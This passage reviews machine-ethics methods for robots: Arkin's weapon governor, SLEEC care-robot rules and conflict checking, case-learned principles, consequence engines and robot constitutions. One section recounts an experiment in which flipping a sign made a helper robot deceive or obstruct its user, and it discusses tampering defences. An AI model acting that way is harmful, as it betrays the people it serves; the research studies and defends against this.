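A single operator can stop an attack instantly, without reading anything first. Arkin compared this control to "a big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Permitting an attack that the governor has blocked requires two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read an explanation of each relevant prohibition and tick it off, and the software reports the override to higher authorities for review. The exclusive OR would be dangerous without this difference, because an operator who pressed the button just after the governor had withdrawn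 permission would switch the weapon back on.

In the report on responsibility, Arkin and colleagues don't recommend overriding a prohibition, and they suggest that designers might leave out the override. The system could then err only by not firing. Leaving it out is reasonable for a weapon but less obviously right for a care robot, which can also injure someone by wrongly refusing to act.

### What the military simulations tested

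The team tested the governor in a simulator. They based one scenario on a 2006 incident in which US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the scenario, a simulated drone finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside a kill zone. Its control software attacks any enemy it has identified, so the governor is the only restraint. The governor applies the rule on cultural property, blocks the attack and reports the reason so that the human commander can be told.

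In another scenario, a convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The rules require attacking convoys, and no prohibition applies to this one. The governor rejects a weapon release position that would damage the hospital and finds one that spares both buildings. The attack could still kill the people in the taxi, because the rules allow limited collateral damage for that target.

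In both runs, the software applied its rules as the designers intended. The simulator told the governor where the cemetery was and who the soldiers were, so the runs did not test whether a real drone could supply these facts. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that existing technology could not identify targets accurately in most wartime situations, and their design assumes that engineers will solve this problem. The responsibility advisor had an even smaller test, in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. Later experiments would have to test whether reading them changes what operators decide.

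In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin said that his team never tried to encode all the laws of war, that the system suited only narrow situations such as clearing a building, and that nobody intended to deploy the prototype. His group's later governor for conversations between patients and carers takes its rules from occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues continued the military work in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper reuses the convoy scene to illustrate a scoring method that tests a weapon system in many simulated variants of a mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum.

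### The grammar of SLEEC rules

Arkin's governor judges actions that other software proposes. In a SLEEC rule, "when" introduces an event and "then" introduces the robot's duty, often with a time limit. One or more hedge clauses, each beginning with "unless", can follow. Each names a condition under which the default duty no longer applies, and a different duty usually replaces it.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a typical example of a rule for a healthcare robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If the user is highly distressed, the robot should open them even then. The default follows the user's wishes, the first exception protects privacy, and the second gives the user's distress priority over privacy.

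*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a team can derive such rules. The paper's example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta at home, and can call for help after a fall or a fire. The robot's developers chose these uses with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

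The team first lists what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users then choose the principles that matter for those capabilities. Because a robot can't detect autonomy, they pick a stand-in it can detect, such as whether the user assents to a call for help, and link it to a capability, in this case voice recognition. They then use these to write the rules. One requires the cooking robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

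### Finding conflicts between rules

Those two rules can conflict, even though each looks sensible alone. Suppose the user falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The robot cannot obey both rules, because the fire rule requires a call by the third minute and the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

Software can find such conflicts before anybody builds the robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe two complementary tools. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a mathematical notation for timed processes and compares them in pairs to find conflicts and rules that another rule makes redundant. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole rule set into logic and searches for situations that cause problems. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, distinguish conflicts that arise every time a rule applies from those that arise only in certain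 situations. Their tool also detects rule sets that are too restrictive for the robot to do its job or that allow something the designers wanted to prevent.

The fall rule was also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbade the robot to call for help when it was most needed. The researchers added a condition to the hedge clause so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then had to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person answers. To remove the conflict with the fire rule, the researchers shortened the ban from four minutes to one. The fire rule always allows two minutes, so the robot now has time to obey both. The drawback is that a refusal protects the user from an unwanted call for only one minute, although nothing then requires the robot to call.

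The tools detect conflicts between values but don't decide which value takes priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case where a patient's new consent settings take effect while a robot is tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors. The new settings forbid the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck. People have to decide whether consent or monitoring comes first and write that into the rules.

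### A patient who stops exercising

The order of the hedge clauses also matters, and a mistake here is easier to miss. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes through diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Their main example applies during training sessions and comes to this:

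- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless she did too few repetitions, in which case encourage her.
- Unless she has already had encouragement, in which case ask her on a screen how she wants to continue.
- Unless the exercise has caused a physical problem, in which case tell her that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues write that the software goes through the clauses from top to bottom, and the last one takes priority. Calinescu and colleagues define the order in the same way, so the outermost true exception takes priority.

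If a patient has stopped short of her target, has already been encouraged and is not in pain, the first two hedge clauses are true and the one about physical problems is false. The robot then asks her on the screen whether she would like to rest, stop or go on. This seems right, because encouraging her again would start to become pressure.

Now suppose that she stopped because her knee hurts, and the robot has not encouraged her yet. The clause about physical problems is true and comes last, so by the stated priority the robot should suspend the session and call the nurse. But De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot checks for physical problems only after it has given encouragement. Their program does the same, because it nests the conditions and reaches each hedge clause only if all the earlier ones are true. Since nobody has encouraged her, the program stops at the first hedge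 clause, and the robot urges her to continue despite her pain.

The two readings give different results for other patients too:

| Patient who has stopped | If the last true clause wins | If the clauses are nested, as in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, no pain | Ask on the screen | Ask on the screen |
| Too few repetitions, never encouraged, in pain | Suspend and alert the nurse | Encourage |
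| All repetitions done, never encouraged, in pain | Suspend and alert the nurse | Show the next exercise |
| All repetitions done after encouragement, no pain | Ask on the screen | Show the next exercise |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily and to let the robot tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary software, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe problems. That may protect a patient who collapses, but it doesn't help one with a sore knee, whom the robot will first encourage at least once.

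Under the other reading, the robot would handle pain better, but it would also interrupt a patient who needed encouragement, finished her set and is ready for the next exercise. The problem is that the rule uses one chain to decide both how to motivate a patient and when to stop for her safety. A separate rule about pain that overrides the rule about motivation would give a sensible result in all four cases.

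The same ambiguity is harder to see in the curtain rule because its default and its last exception both open the curtains. If the user is distressed but dressed, the robot opens them on either reading. The ambiguity is more worrying in the rehabilitation centre's rule about meals. Its last clause alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, but the earlier clauses concern a patient who is asleep and dreaming. If the program nests this rule too, a patient who is awake and at risk only gets a reminder to eat.

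Formal logic removes such ambiguity only when somebody chooses the right translation. Some formalisations have used "or" for "unless", and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* criticises this choice because it makes a chain of exceptions inconsistent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates SLEEC rules into classical logic, and the exercise robot's program follows that version. The translation is exact, but a nurse who reads the English rule may still expect the robot to do something else.

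### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

SLEEC@run.time, a system by De Sanctis and colleagues, runs as a monitoring loop around the robot's software. One component collects data from the robot's sensors and the patient's smartwatch and turns them into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". A second uses the rules to work out which duties apply under those conditions. A third translates those duties into tasks, which the robot carries out before anything it had already planned. The loop can therefore require an action, such as alerting a nurse, as well as block one.

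The rules are separate from the rest of the software, so staff can replace them while the robot is running. This partly provides the run-time flexibility that Autili and colleagues call for. But any new rule can conflict with the old ones, so somebody has to repeat the checks each time. The program also includes conditions that must never occur, such as having a duty to open a door and a duty to close it at the same time.

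To test the system, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions, such as a patient who is asleep, has low blood sugar and has refused to share data. They fed these to the software as if a robot had sensed them, and the resulting duties matched the ones the rules prescribed in all 750 cases. This is good evidence that the program applies the rules correctly, but it can't show that the rules are right, because the rules defined the correct answers. For example, if the combinations included a patient in pain whom nobody had encouraged, encouragement counted as the correct response.

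Four experts had reviewed the rules beforehand and suggested several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods. A physiotherapist or a patient might have questioned the order of the exercise clauses.

The monitoring loop took 76.1 milliseconds on average to turn a change in conditions into a duty, and 104 at most. The rule engine accounted for 1.68 milliseconds of that average. In tests with artificial rule sets, the engine's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set about the size of the largest published one, with 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds. These delays don't matter when a robot is deciding whether to encourage a patient, but an arm moving at one metre a second travels nearly 8 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so stopping it on contact needs a faster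 controller.

The researchers also tried one of the nine rules, the exercise rule, on ARI, a humanoid robot. The robot displayed exercises and asked the user for input when the rule required it. The prototype did not yet implement time limits such as the one-minute rest.

### A governor that learns to recognise wrong actions

Writing conditions by hand is slow, and a robot may receive an instruction that no rule mentions. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network classifies the instruction and a hand-written rule determines what happens next. The researchers trained the network, a small language model called DistilBERT, on short descriptions of actions that people had labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. The model only classifies descriptions, whereas a robot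 constitution gives a foundation model written principles to follow.

Given a description of a task, the network outputs a probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (probability of unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance).

Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities, safe and unsafe, and variance measures how far apart they are. Variance is highest when the network is most certain, so the formula adds some risk to a task for being clearly safe. A task with a 90 percent probability of being unsafe scores about 0.6. The robot arm performs a task if the task's score is below a preset threshold, and otherwise moves to a safe pose.

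On descriptions held back from training, the network was right about 73 percent of the time. It missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe actions (about 33 percent) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (about 22 percent). The researchers describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but it missed a larger share of unsafe actions than it blocked of acceptable ones, and a conservative filter should do the reverse. The network's errors on new descriptions also grew worse as training continued, a sign that it was memorising its examples.

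The robot tasks were simulated, and the governor received only their descriptions, so an instruction to pour hot water gets the same score whether or not somebody's hand is under the spout. The researchers intend the governor to work alongside physical safety controls, and plan to add cameras and proximity sensors.

### What the rules guarantee, and what perception has to supply

A hand-written rule can guarantee that the software will select the prescribed action, provided the conditions are reported correctly. A learned classifier with 73 percent accuracy offers no comparable guarantee. Mathematical tools can extend the guarantee to the design of a whole robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe a flawed design in which the cooking robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. A verification tool checked the design against the fall rule and found a sequence of events,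 which testers might never have tried, in which the call for help came after the four-minute limit.

But the guarantee holds only if the conditions reported to the software are correct. The exercise rule depends on whether the patient is exercising, how many repetitions she has done, whether she has been encouraged, and whether she has a physical problem. If the robot judged each of these four conditions correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Some errors would not change the outcome, but overlooking pain would, because the software would apply the rule as if she had no physical problem.

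Designers also have to decide what the software should assume when it has no information. Arkin's governor and the original fall rule both treat "unknown" as "no", with unwanted results. In the governor, a prohibition blocks an attack only if the evidence shows that it applies, so the software treats a cemetery as open ground if the map omits it and the sensors fail to recognise it. The fall rule treated silence as a refusal of help.

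A rule can treat "unknown" as a third possibility besides true and false. Arkin's governor does something like this for targets. The robot may not attack a target that it has not identified with enough certainty, but it can move to get a better view. A care robot that can't tell whether a patient is in pain could ask her before encouraging her.

Some conditions also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person's consent may hold for days or weeks, while a robot updates its picture of the world several times a second. A patient who refused a tablet this morning may accept it this afternoon, so the designer must decide how long a recorded refusal stays valid and when the robot should ask again.

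## Principles learned from cases, and choices made by predicting consequences

Whoever writes a SLEEC rule about refused medicine has to decide in advance which refusals the robot will accept. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, tried to get that answer from examples instead. Ethicists judge particular cases, and a program searches for a principle that produces the same verdicts. Alan Winfield and his colleagues had the robot simulate the consequences of each possible action and pick the one with the best predicted outcome. People still supply the values in both approaches, but as scores and examples rather than rules.

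### Scoring a refusal of treatment

The Andersons' program MedEthEx (2006) advised health workers on a single question, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three prima facie duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty. On harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably allow preventable severe harm. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous when it rests on a good enough understanding of the facts and is not distorted by outside pressure or by things like pain or irrational fear.

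The Andersons trained the program on four cases. The scores are for harm, good and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
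| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. In the antibiotic case, accepting leads by 3 on autonomy and trails by 4 on both other duties. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It found that one action is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

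- It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 1 on harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 3 on good and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It trails by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on good and 1 on autonomy.

Under this principle, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose the patient a large benefit. The scales allow 18 combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy. The worker should accept the refusal in 11 of them and try again in 7. The Andersons report that the principle gave the right answer in the 14 combinations they had not used for training. They took the right answers from the work of bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own project's ethicist, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree.

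### The refused tablet, solved

The same arithmetic applies to the care robot's patient. Suppose she refuses her heart drug because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, and missing it would do severe harm. Trying again scores (+2, 0, −1) and accepting her refusal scores (−2, 0, +1). Trying again leads by 4 on harm and trails by only 2 on autonomy, so the robot should explain and remind her again. If she makes the same mistake about a vitamin, the scores are (0, +1, −1) and (0, −1, +1). The benefit is too small to justify pressing her, so the robot should accept. If she fully understands what the heart drug does and still refuses, accepting leads by 3 on autonomy, and the robot should accept however severe the harm.

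A robot can rarely tell which of these refusals it is facing. The Andersons' version for robots doesn't require it to, because it drops the condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how they put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can bring a patient her medicine, remind her to take it and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how many hours it takes for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The robot raises its harm and benefit scores as time passes. According to the article, it should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare.

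This simplified example uses MedEthEx's minimum leads for harm and good and assumes that the scores rise evenly. The patient refuses at 8 a.m., and the doctor has specified that severe harm would occur after eight hours. No harm has built up yet, so the robot accepts the refusal. By 10 a.m., acting scores +0.5 on harm and doing nothing scores −0.5. This lead of 1 is enough for the robot to remind her again, and if she disregards the reminder, it emails the doctor.

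If she could lose a large benefit, the lead has to reach 3, which takes until two in the afternoon. If she could lose only a small benefit, the lead never exceeds 2 and the robot never sends an email. This matches the verdict the Andersons assumed for a medicine that only makes a patient more comfortable. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, score that case as (0, +1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, +2) for not notifying.

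Dropping the condition about autonomy matters most for people like the man with the religious objection. Under MedEthEx, his refusal is final, but the robot would email his doctor. This seems defensible, because a doctor can find out whether he has thought it through and the robot probably can't. But the email still discloses a decision he may have considered private.

### How GenEth learns, and a case it gets wrong

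*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other kinds of decision. It has no built-in list of duties. An ethicist describes a case, names the features that matter and picks the better action, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. The program starts from a principle so loose that every action counts as better than every other. It then raises the minimum lead an action needs on each duty until the principle accepts no wrong verdicts. If the principle then also rejects a right verdict, the program adds an alternative set of minimums.

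In GenEth's main example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. In one case the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist leaves the driver in control. GenEth learns from this only that the better action must not score more than 1 point below the other on respect for the driver's autonomy. In the next case the driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The principle gives the wrong answer here, so GenEth adds that an action is also better if it scores at least 1 point higher than the other on staying in lane.

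Sometimes two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a missing feature or a finer scale. This is a practical response to philosophers who doubt that anyone can list every morally relevant condition. The list can grow, but only after somebody thinks of a case that shows what is missing.

Such gaps are easy to find. Under the principle GenEth derived from six driving cases, one action can be preferable to another solely because it better keeps the car in its lane, or solely because it better prevents imminent harm. If a driver can avoid a child by swerving into a clear lane, the principle therefore ranks staying in lane above swerving and also ranks swerving above staying in lane. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against an injury, so the program had no example from which to limit what lane-keeping could justify.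 Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything a driving system needs, and one more case would repair this fault. But the principle was complete and consistent with all its training cases, so a designer who checked only those would not have found the fault.

### What the ethicists thought

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched the program's, and on each question most of the ethicists chose the program's answer.

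One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also training cases, so those tested whether other ethicists shared the verdicts the program had learned from. Only about 11 questions tested whether the principles extended to new cases. Anderson and Anderson think an autonomous system is unlikely to be given decisions about refused treatment, the most contested area, because they are so sensitive. They consider medication reminders less sensitive, though their robot also has to decide what to do when the patient refuses.

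The Andersons later connected the learned principle to a simulated Nao robot. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the robot chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. It repeatedly scored the actions on duties that included keeping commitments, staying ready for work and preventing harm. The robot can explain a choice more directly than most neural networks can, by citing the scores and the part of the principle that decided it. Anderson and Anderson add that it can also point to the original case behind that part.

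Hooker and Kim doubt the ethicists' intuitions on which the method is based. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable. They admit in a footnote that their evidence for the second point is indirect, because the review they cite compared ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs. They also object that the method doesn't help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not decide such cases. Hooker and Kim respond that a machine may have no way to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is true when a patient has refused a tablet, because the machine's silence would also have consequences.

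Their objection about autonomy is less convincing. They imagine a company that gets an innocent manager jailed to please ten thousand shareholders. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This assumes that the program adds up the scores, but in MedEthEx no benefit, however large, can justify an action that scores more than 2 points below the alternative on autonomy. The objection does apply to the simpler principle in the Nao robot, which sets no such limit. The robot's short list of actions protects people instead, since the worst it can do is send an email.

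Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with a test of consistency. A person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone who has those reasons acts the same way. Somebody who steals a watch because the shop has no security fails the test, since the shop would install security if everyone did the same. The test removes the need to poll ethicists, but a programmer would still have to judge what people could reasonably expect to happen if everyone acted alike.

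### A robot that simulates before it acts

Winfield's consequence engine is a simulator that runs inside the robot. It repeatedly lists the robot's possible actions, predicts what each would do to the robot and the people nearby, scores the predictions, and passes the best action to the controller. Nobody has to write a rule for each situation, but the robot needs a model of how people move and react.

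Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published the first experiments in 2014. They used robots the size of hockey pucks, with some standing in for people. One robot ran the engine with a rule much like Asimov's law on harm. When a "person" headed for a hole, the robot was supposed to move into its path, and it did so every time over dozens of runs.

The researchers then sent two "people" towards danger at the same time. The robot often saved one, usually the slightly closer one, and occasionally it was fast enough to save both. But in 14 of 33 runs it took so long to choose between them that both fell in.

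This can happen when a control loop makes a new choice each time it runs. If the two rescues score almost the same, a small movement can reverse their order, and the robot turns round before it has reached anybody. One remedy is to add a rule about whom to save first, such as children before adults, but this raises the disputes about ranking lives that the German commission tried to avoid. A simpler remedy is to make the robot stick with its first choice unless the alternative becomes much better. That would stop most of the dithering without ranking one life above another, although the designers still wouldn't know whether the first choice was fair.

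### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, asked how easily somebody could turn such a robot against the people it was meant to help. They used two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. The red one stood in for a person and the blue one was its assistant. The arena had two buttons, one for a reward and one for a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which.

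About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It guessed the person's goal from the direction of movement, and assumed that the person would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each predicted outcome with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Somebody who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, somebody a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and somebody a metre away scores more than 0.99.

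The ethical version used only the person's score. When the person headed for the wrong button, doing nothing scored about 0.08 and pointing to the right button scored almost 1, so the assistant waved its arms and pointed. When the person was already heading for the right button, it did not interfere.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When they replaced the person's score with the assistant's own, the assistant walked to the rewarded button and blocked the person's path. When they instead put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the assistant pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the person was already making a mistake. They conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

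The experiment proves that the change is easy, at least for somebody who can edit the code. It supports the conclusion less strongly, because reversing a sign would corrupt almost any program that ranks options. A robot using GenEth's principle would do the worst action first if it sorted its actions in reverse order, and an ordinary navigation program that steers away from people could be made to steer towards them. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that this takes more work. An ethical robot adds a model of what people want and how they will respond to it, and a malicious version can exploit that model.

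The list of actions a robot can choose from matters as much as the score it uses to choose. The designers gave the helpful assistant the option of pointing to the wrong button, though it never needs to do so. Without that option, the aggressive version could still get in the way or withhold help, but it could not mislead anybody by pointing. A designer can therefore limit the damage by leaving out actions that an honest robot does not need, and by setting physical limits that apply whatever action the software selects.

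Vanderelst and Winfield consider other defences, such as encrypting the ethical rules or making the robot check them against a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would run without explicit ethics, which is better than running with reversed ethics, but an attacker could then switch off the protection just by blocking the connection. They also warn against letting users adjust a robot's ethical settings, because a user or a support engineer could move its behaviour outside acceptable limits by mistake or on purpose.

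### Letting users set the priorities

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, June 2026) gives users such settings. It deals with a robot in a public place that somebody interrupts while it is helping somebody else. Memon and Autili, who both worked on the framework, also wrote the research agenda on letting preferences take shape at run time, and the framework implements part of that agenda in working software.

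Each user fills in an ethical profile through an app, ranking from 1 to 5 how strongly the robot should favour certain groups. In the example, the robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom in a shopping mall. Bob, who is elderly, asks it to guide him to the pharmacy. These are the ranks that matter:

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
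| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The robot adds up the ranks that apply to each request. Under Alice's profile, her request scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2. Under Bob's profile, hers scores 5 + 3 = 8 and his scores 4. Alice's request scores higher under both profiles.

The robot reaches this result by negotiating internally between the two users' profiles, revealing one condition at a time. It first presents Bob's age to Alice's profile, but the offer fails because 2 is less than 7. It then presents Alice's child to Bob's profile, and this offer succeeds because 5 is more than 4. The robot never has to reveal to Bob's profile that Alice is in a hurry, and neither user learns anything about the other. If the negotiation fails, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served. Laws and emergencies override the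 profiles.

Reichert and colleagues invented profiles for ten users and tested every pair in both roles, making 90 cases. The robot's decision matched the expected one in every case. The researchers had worked out the expected decisions from the same profiles, so the test checked whether the program worked as designed, not whether its decisions were fair. Decisions took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 groups to rank. The tests were all in simulation, and the design assumes that users are mostly honest about their needs, although the robot can verify some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass.

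These settings are much safer than the ones Vanderelst and Winfield had in mind, because the worst a user can do is make somebody wait. But adding ranks can produce results that users might not expect. Alice gives people with health conditions her top rank, 5. If a sick person with no other listed condition interrupted her, her profile would still put her first, by 7 to 5. Nobody asked her whether a child and a hurry together outweigh an illness. The settings may also be unfair to the person who interrupts. Alice ranks disabled people at 2, and it is hard to see why a disabled stranger's wait should depend on the preferences of whoever is using the robot.

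### Who chooses the cases, the duties and the weights

When a system learns principles from cases, the people who select and score the cases make the moral decisions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) explains that before GenEth can use a case, ethicists must agree on which features matter, how far each action satisfies or violates the duties, and which action is better. This requirement excludes many of the hardest cases and leaves the judgement to a small profession. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth's reliance on experts with the Moral Machine, which collected verdicts from the public.

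The Andersons prefer experts because they think that long reflection on ethics improves judgement. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they add that evolution has inclined people to favour themselves and their own group, and that designers can build machines without this bias. A machine's motives can be free of it, but a biased selection of cases would still produce a biased principle. None of the five judges in their test took part as a patient, although patients know better than most what it is like to be reminded repeatedly.

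An AI model can now collect the cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to find conflicts between two duties in four classic books. A logic checker then tested whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. The researchers paired each of these dilemmas with five ethical theories, which gave 780 prompts for training other language models. This is far quicker than interviewing ethicists, but the checker can't establish which duty should prevail, and old books are a questionable guide to what happens on a hospital ward. The paper also found that rewarding models for their own moral arguments made them decisive but easy to sway, which is a poor combination in a robot that a determined patient or relative might try to persuade.

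The choice of duties can matter more than the scores. The assistant in the button experiment had no duty to be honest or to leave people alone. It pointed to the correct button because the person would gain from it, and would have pointed to the wrong one if lying had scored better. GenEth can add a missing duty when cases show that it is needed. Reichert and colleagues suggest bringing in ethicists and user groups to decide what a profile should contain, because engineers may build in their own beliefs without noticing.

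Weights are the least visible choice. *METHAD*, a later program that advises on clinical ethics, passes factors such as a patient's capacity to decide through a network of weighted connections, and each weight affects how much the patient's wishes count. MedEthEx instead sets minimum leads, which are easier to inspect. Even so, the care robot's behaviour depends heavily on what the doctor enters. In the timetable for the heart drug, the robot waits two hours before it acts on the refusal. If the doctor had entered "some" harm instead of severe harm, it would have waited four. The patient has no say in how long the robot waits, but a designer could let her choose, within a limit set by the doctor.

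## Rules in ordinary language that an AI model reads

GenEth and the consequence engine both need somebody to turn moral considerations into numbers. A robot that uses a foundation model can instead take a rule as an English sentence. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that foundation models can now follow such rules directly.

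The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are concerned with semantic safety, which means avoiding harms that depend on what things are and mean. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or give peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. Nobody could list every rule of this kind, and limiting the force of the robot's arm would prevent neither harm.

### How a model applies a written rule

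A robot constitution is a list of rules that the software puts at the start of the model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A check then has four steps:

1. The model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction.
2. It answers whether the instruction violates the constitution.
3. If it finds a violation, it gives a reason, cites the rule and suggests a correction.
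4. The robot rejects the instruction or follows the corrected one.

In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

The method came from Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for chatbots in 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. AutoRT (2024), an early Google DeepMind system for directing many robots at once, was the first to apply the method to robots. Its language model criticised its own plans using a hand-written constitution of safety rules and rules about what the robot's body could do. Sermanet and colleagues thought a hand-written list would miss too many unusual dangers, so they set out to generate one from data.

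Sermanet and colleagues argue that giving a model a written constitution is useful even if some models have enough common sense to write the rules themselves, because models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may lack safety knowledge. People can also read a constitution, edit it and see which rule the model cited.

### Test questions from photographs and hospital records

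The team built a set of tests called the ASIMOV benchmark to measure semantic safety. For the picture questions, they took random frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices. They used Gemini to propose a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator to make the change. Gemini then generated several situations for each picture, along with good, neutral and bad instructions. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

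A model could often answer these questions from the words alone, so the team collected 59 more scenes by hand in which the answer depends on the picture. One instruction is to place a finger under an object, and only the image shows what the object is.

Other questions came from injury reports. About 100 US hospitals supply a national surveillance system with roughly 500,000 reports a year, each with a short account of what happened. The team gave Gemini the 2023 reports and had it generate scenes from the injured person's point of view. In one, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a chair to reach a high shelf, and the model has to answer whether standing on the very edge of the chair is undesirable. A third group consists of dilemmas, some from science fiction.

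The collection contains almost three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them, all in the test set. A model's score is the percentage of its verdicts that match the human labels.

### How the constitutions grew

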